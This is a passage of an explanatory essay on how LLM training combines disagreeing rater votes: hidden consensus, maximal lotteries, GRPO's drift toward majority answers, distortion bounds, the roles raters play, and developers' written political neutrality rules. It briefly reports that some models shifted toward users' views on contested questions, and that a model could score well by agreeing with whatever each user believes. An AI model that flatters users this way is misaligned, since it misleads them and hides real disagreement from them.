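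On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers "hidden consensus", because a method that keeps only the top answer would discard them. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent, which could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

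The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 81% of prompts would have passed the same test. The paper also reports that the answers labeled A seemed dominant when only one winner counted, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, even though B had more acceptances in total. Random acceptance at each label's own rate, with ties going to the earlier letter, would produce about 58, 35 and 14 wins, so A's apparent dominance probably comes from how the researchers broke ties.

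The study does establish that people often accept several answers when the format lets them. If 80% of people would accept either of two answers, a forced choice between them may come out near 50/50, and the resulting flat reward does no harm. Training should favor both answers over a third that only 20% would accept. Ordinary reward models can represent this because they score every answer instead of keeping only a winner, but long training with a weak KL penalty eliminates the runner-up.

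The objection to rewarding acceptability is that it favors bland answers, which voting theorists also say of the Borda count. "Immigration is a complex issue with many perspectives" might get close to 100% approval and help nobody. A person who asks for the best argument for cutting immigration wants an answer that many people would mark as unacceptable. The developer would therefore have to ask raters whether an answer is acceptable as a response to that request, and they may well disagree about that too.

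### Matching the spread of opinion

If a model always argues for the view that 52% of people hold, no one who asks it will hear the other view. A model that gave each answer as often as people hold it would avoid this. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from a mixture of views also keeps a model from repeating a few high-reward responses over many uses, which is especially useful in creative work.

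Ordinary RLHF reproduces the raters' split only by coincidence, because maximizing a fixed score for each answer tends toward a single winner.

One possible solution is to use maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a winner. The rule is based on a game in which two players each assign a probability to every answer, then draw an answer using those probabilities. The player whose answer more raters prefer wins by the size of the majority. A maximal lottery is a choice of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. In the earlier example of a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it gives each answer a probability of one third.

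A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an answer that beats every other in a majority vote. On the 52/48 immigration pair, it always chooses the answer in favor of raising immigration. It is therefore a form of majority rule that mixes answers only when majority preferences form a cycle.

To match a spread of opinion, the reward for one sampled answer has to depend on the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (November 2026) tested such a reward on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions along with the distribution of answers in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly selected adult of a given country. For each question, it gave K sampled answers, and each answer y earned

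2 · t(y) − (share of the other K − 1 samples that gave the same answer),

where t(y) is the share of that country's respondents who chose y. Popular answers earn more, and repeated answers earn less. The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the country's.

GRPO doesn't reach that point, because it scores each answer against its group's average. Suppose raters split 52/48 on a question and the model samples two answers. If the answers differ, neither is penalized for repetition, so they earn 1.04 and 0.96, and GRPO reinforces the more popular one. If they match, both lose the same amount for repetition, so both rewards equal the average and the model doesn't change. The repetition penalty therefore never affects training, and every update that changes the model favors the majority answer.

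The researchers measured error by squaring the difference between the model's probability and the population's for each option and adding the results. On a 52/48 question, a model that always gives the majority answer has an error of 0.46, and one that answers 70/30 has an error of about 0.06. These were the average errors on 510 questions the model hadn't seen in training:

| Training | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
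|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same. Team-GRPO, the paper's corrected version, credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group's reward, so a repeated answer's credit is reduced by the reward its partner loses.

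Larger groups didn't solve the problem for GRPO. By the paper's formula, if people split 60/40 on a question, GRPO would settle at 80/20 with groups of four samples, about 73/27 with eight, and 70/30 with very large groups.

The researchers built this reward from known survey results to match a distribution, rather than fitting a reward model to pooled votes, so the experiment doesn't test whether pooled votes give flat rewards or weak training pressure. It does show that a training algorithm can turn a reward meant to preserve disagreement into something close to majority rule. The model also chose from fixed options, for which the population's answers were known. Nobody has such figures for most open-ended questions, and someone would still have to decide whose opinions to match. The researchers advise choosing target populations with care.

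A deeper objection is that each person sees only one answer. Someone who gets a one-sided essay on immigration gains little from knowing that the next user may get the opposite one. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, add that a model can match the population's views overall by agreeing with whatever each user already thinks. They want disagreement to be visible within the conversation, with the model marking the limits of the view it gives, pointing out conflicts between values, and changing its position in response to reasons rather than the user's annoyance. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to shift toward the user's view on contested questions and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons.

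Personalization can also hide disagreement from users. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) learns several reward functions and weights them by context, so opposed groups don't have to share one score. But a restrictionist who only ever gets restrictionist answers can't tell from them that anyone disagrees.

### Counting how much people care

The last aim is to choose whatever does people the most good on average. In the Pell Grant example, under majority voting, a mild preference among 80% of users overrides a need that matters far more to the other 20%. With this aim, the reward for an answer would be its average benefit over everyone, so training could push strongly in one direction even when the vote is 50/50, if one side has much more at stake.

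Votes don't contain the information needed to maximize average benefit. Gölz and colleagues measured in 2025 how much benefit can be lost as a result. Their measure, called distortion, is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a training method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, and a method with a distortion of 3 can end up with only a third of it.

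Their model puts every benefit between 0 and 1. If A's benefit to a person exceeds B's by d, that person votes for A with probability σ(k · d), where k measures how decisively people choose. (The paper writes k as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) With k = 5, a person votes for the better option 99% of the time when the gap is 1, the largest possible.

The loss comes from ties like the one described earlier, in which a small minority gains a lot from one answer and everyone else gains slightly from each of the other answers. With k = 5, the minority's answer can tie with every other answer and still be about 2.5 times as good as they are on average. If there are many answers and every pair is tied, no method can tell which answer is the minority's.

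This is the general limit. With one vote per person, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2. The results for particular methods are:

| Method | Model can move freely | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Between about k and a multiple of k² | Can grow exponentially with k, or without any limit |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |

"Without any limit" applies when the developer chooses the two answers in a comparison in a correlated way. In the right-hand column, the comparison is with the best model that stays equally close to the starting point.

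Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, instead of giving each answer a single score. It then trains the language model against versions of itself until no alternative would win more often. Without a KL penalty, the result is a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that its guarantee holds for any starting model and any way of sampling comparisons, so on this measure it is clearly better than RLHF.

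These are worst cases, however, and they depend on how people vote. More decisive raters mean a larger k, which makes the limit worse. If people with the largest gap picked their favorite 99.99% of the time, k would be about 9 and the limit about 4.6. Hesitation helps because people who hardly care split their votes, which leaves more influence to those who care a lot.

In the Pell Grant example, the outcome depends on how consistently high-income users vote for the answer they prefer. If they vote as the model assumes with k = 5, their preference is so mild that they vote against showing the grant information only 56% of the time. Low-income users nearly always vote for showing it, and it wins with about 55% of the vote. But if high-income users always vote for the answer that suits them slightly better, showing the information loses 80 to 20, and Nash learning follows the majority just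 as RLHF does. People probably do vote quite consistently on some matters that affect them little, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks for contested prompts.

A developer could collect better information, such as ratings of how much an answer matters to someone. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to choose can also provide some of this information. But if how strongly people say they care affects the outcome, they have a reason to exaggerate, and we have no agreed way to compare one person's benefit with another's.

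### What the raters are there to do

A developer can choose between the five aims more easily after deciding why it is consulting raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the people affected, whether or not it is correct.

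| Role | Who should rate | What to do with disagreement | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Treat it as noise | Whether the model's tone should be excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually take the majority's answer | Whether a medication dosage is correct |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the shares | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive |
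| Authority | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair rule, perhaps majority vote | Whether to take a stance on who won the 2020 US election |

The same 60/40 vote can therefore justify different rewards. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of being right about a dosage, independently of the others. The majority of 101 raters will then be right 98% of the time, so a large reward margin is justified. But if 60% of a community finds a lyric offensive, the label should be 60% rather than 98%, because the share of people offended is itself the finding.

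Many developers have collected raters' votes without deciding which role the raters should play. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Both practices fit extension, but the instructions asked labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which a labeler could take as a request for company policy, a personal view or community standards. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Worse, a company could remove raters who disagreed with it and then present its model's behavior as the public's choice.

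Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each kind of judgment, with its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. Political controversies would go to the authority pipeline, since reasonable people persistently disagree about them and the public has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, nothing is lost when a few dozen contractors' votes on immigration put only weak pressure on the model, because the contractors had no authority over the question, but it would be a mistake to ask nobody else.

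One answer often needs all three roles. An answer about immigration, for example, contains claims about wages, a tone and a stance, and somebody has to decide how much each should count. Coyne acknowledges that how to weight them is still an open question, and notes that using a single reward also weights them, but implicitly.

### Written rules for political topics

Large developers now publish a target for political prompts that isn't derived from pooled rater votes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards responses that are closer to a set of written traits. One trait that Anthropic has used, which the post dates to early 2024, is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another lists immigration among the topics on which the model should give information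 or discuss different perspectives without taking sides.

The incentives are partly political. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

If a model is rewarded for these traits, training pressure can be strong even when the public is evenly split. A response that argues for more immigration and one that argues for less both violate the traits, so their rewards should still be close, but now by design. The gap between either one and a balanced response can be as large as the gap on the broken program, and it pushes the model strongly toward neutrality.

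People who disagree about immigration may still agree about whether a model treated both sides equally. Anthropic tests this with pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, and checks whether the two responses are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. In a similar test, two human graders agreed 85% of the time. If every item divided people in the same way, each would split them about 92 to 8. The split on the immigration pair itself was 52 to 48. Some of the graders' agreement is automatic, though, because graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree.

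The main evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt (instructions the model sees before each conversation) that asked for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The test covers mostly American politics and only single replies. A model that argued eagerly for whatever each user believed could also score well, and Vishwarupe and colleagues worry about that behavior.

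Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also describes even-handedness as a principle in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's intended values, and says that character training builds this principle in and the system prompt reinforces it.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a target for training and evaluation. In the Spec, objectivity is a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI says it writes such rules down because even a more intelligent model can't work out the right tradeoff between values when there is no single answer everyone accepts.

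OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turns the rule into a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased from five political angles. A grader model checks the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

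Written rules have therefore at least partly replaced pooled votes on these prompts. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which says it rewards the traits directly. OpenAI says different behaviors need different training methods but doesn't specify which it uses for objectivity. Neither company's posts report how many human comparisons on political prompts still go into training, or how much a model changes when they are left out. Some of the neutrality in the finished products also comes from system prompts, which don't change the model.

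The rules also shift disagreement to how they should be applied. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", so someone has to decide which topics lack one. People who disagree about immigration may also disagree about whether "illegal" or "undocumented" is the neutral word. OpenAI says that dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec and that public feedback has led to many changes. In Coyne's terms this is still mostly extension, since staff decide which comments to adopt. Coyne's closest example of the alternative is Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen to be representative, writes the principles and the model applies them.
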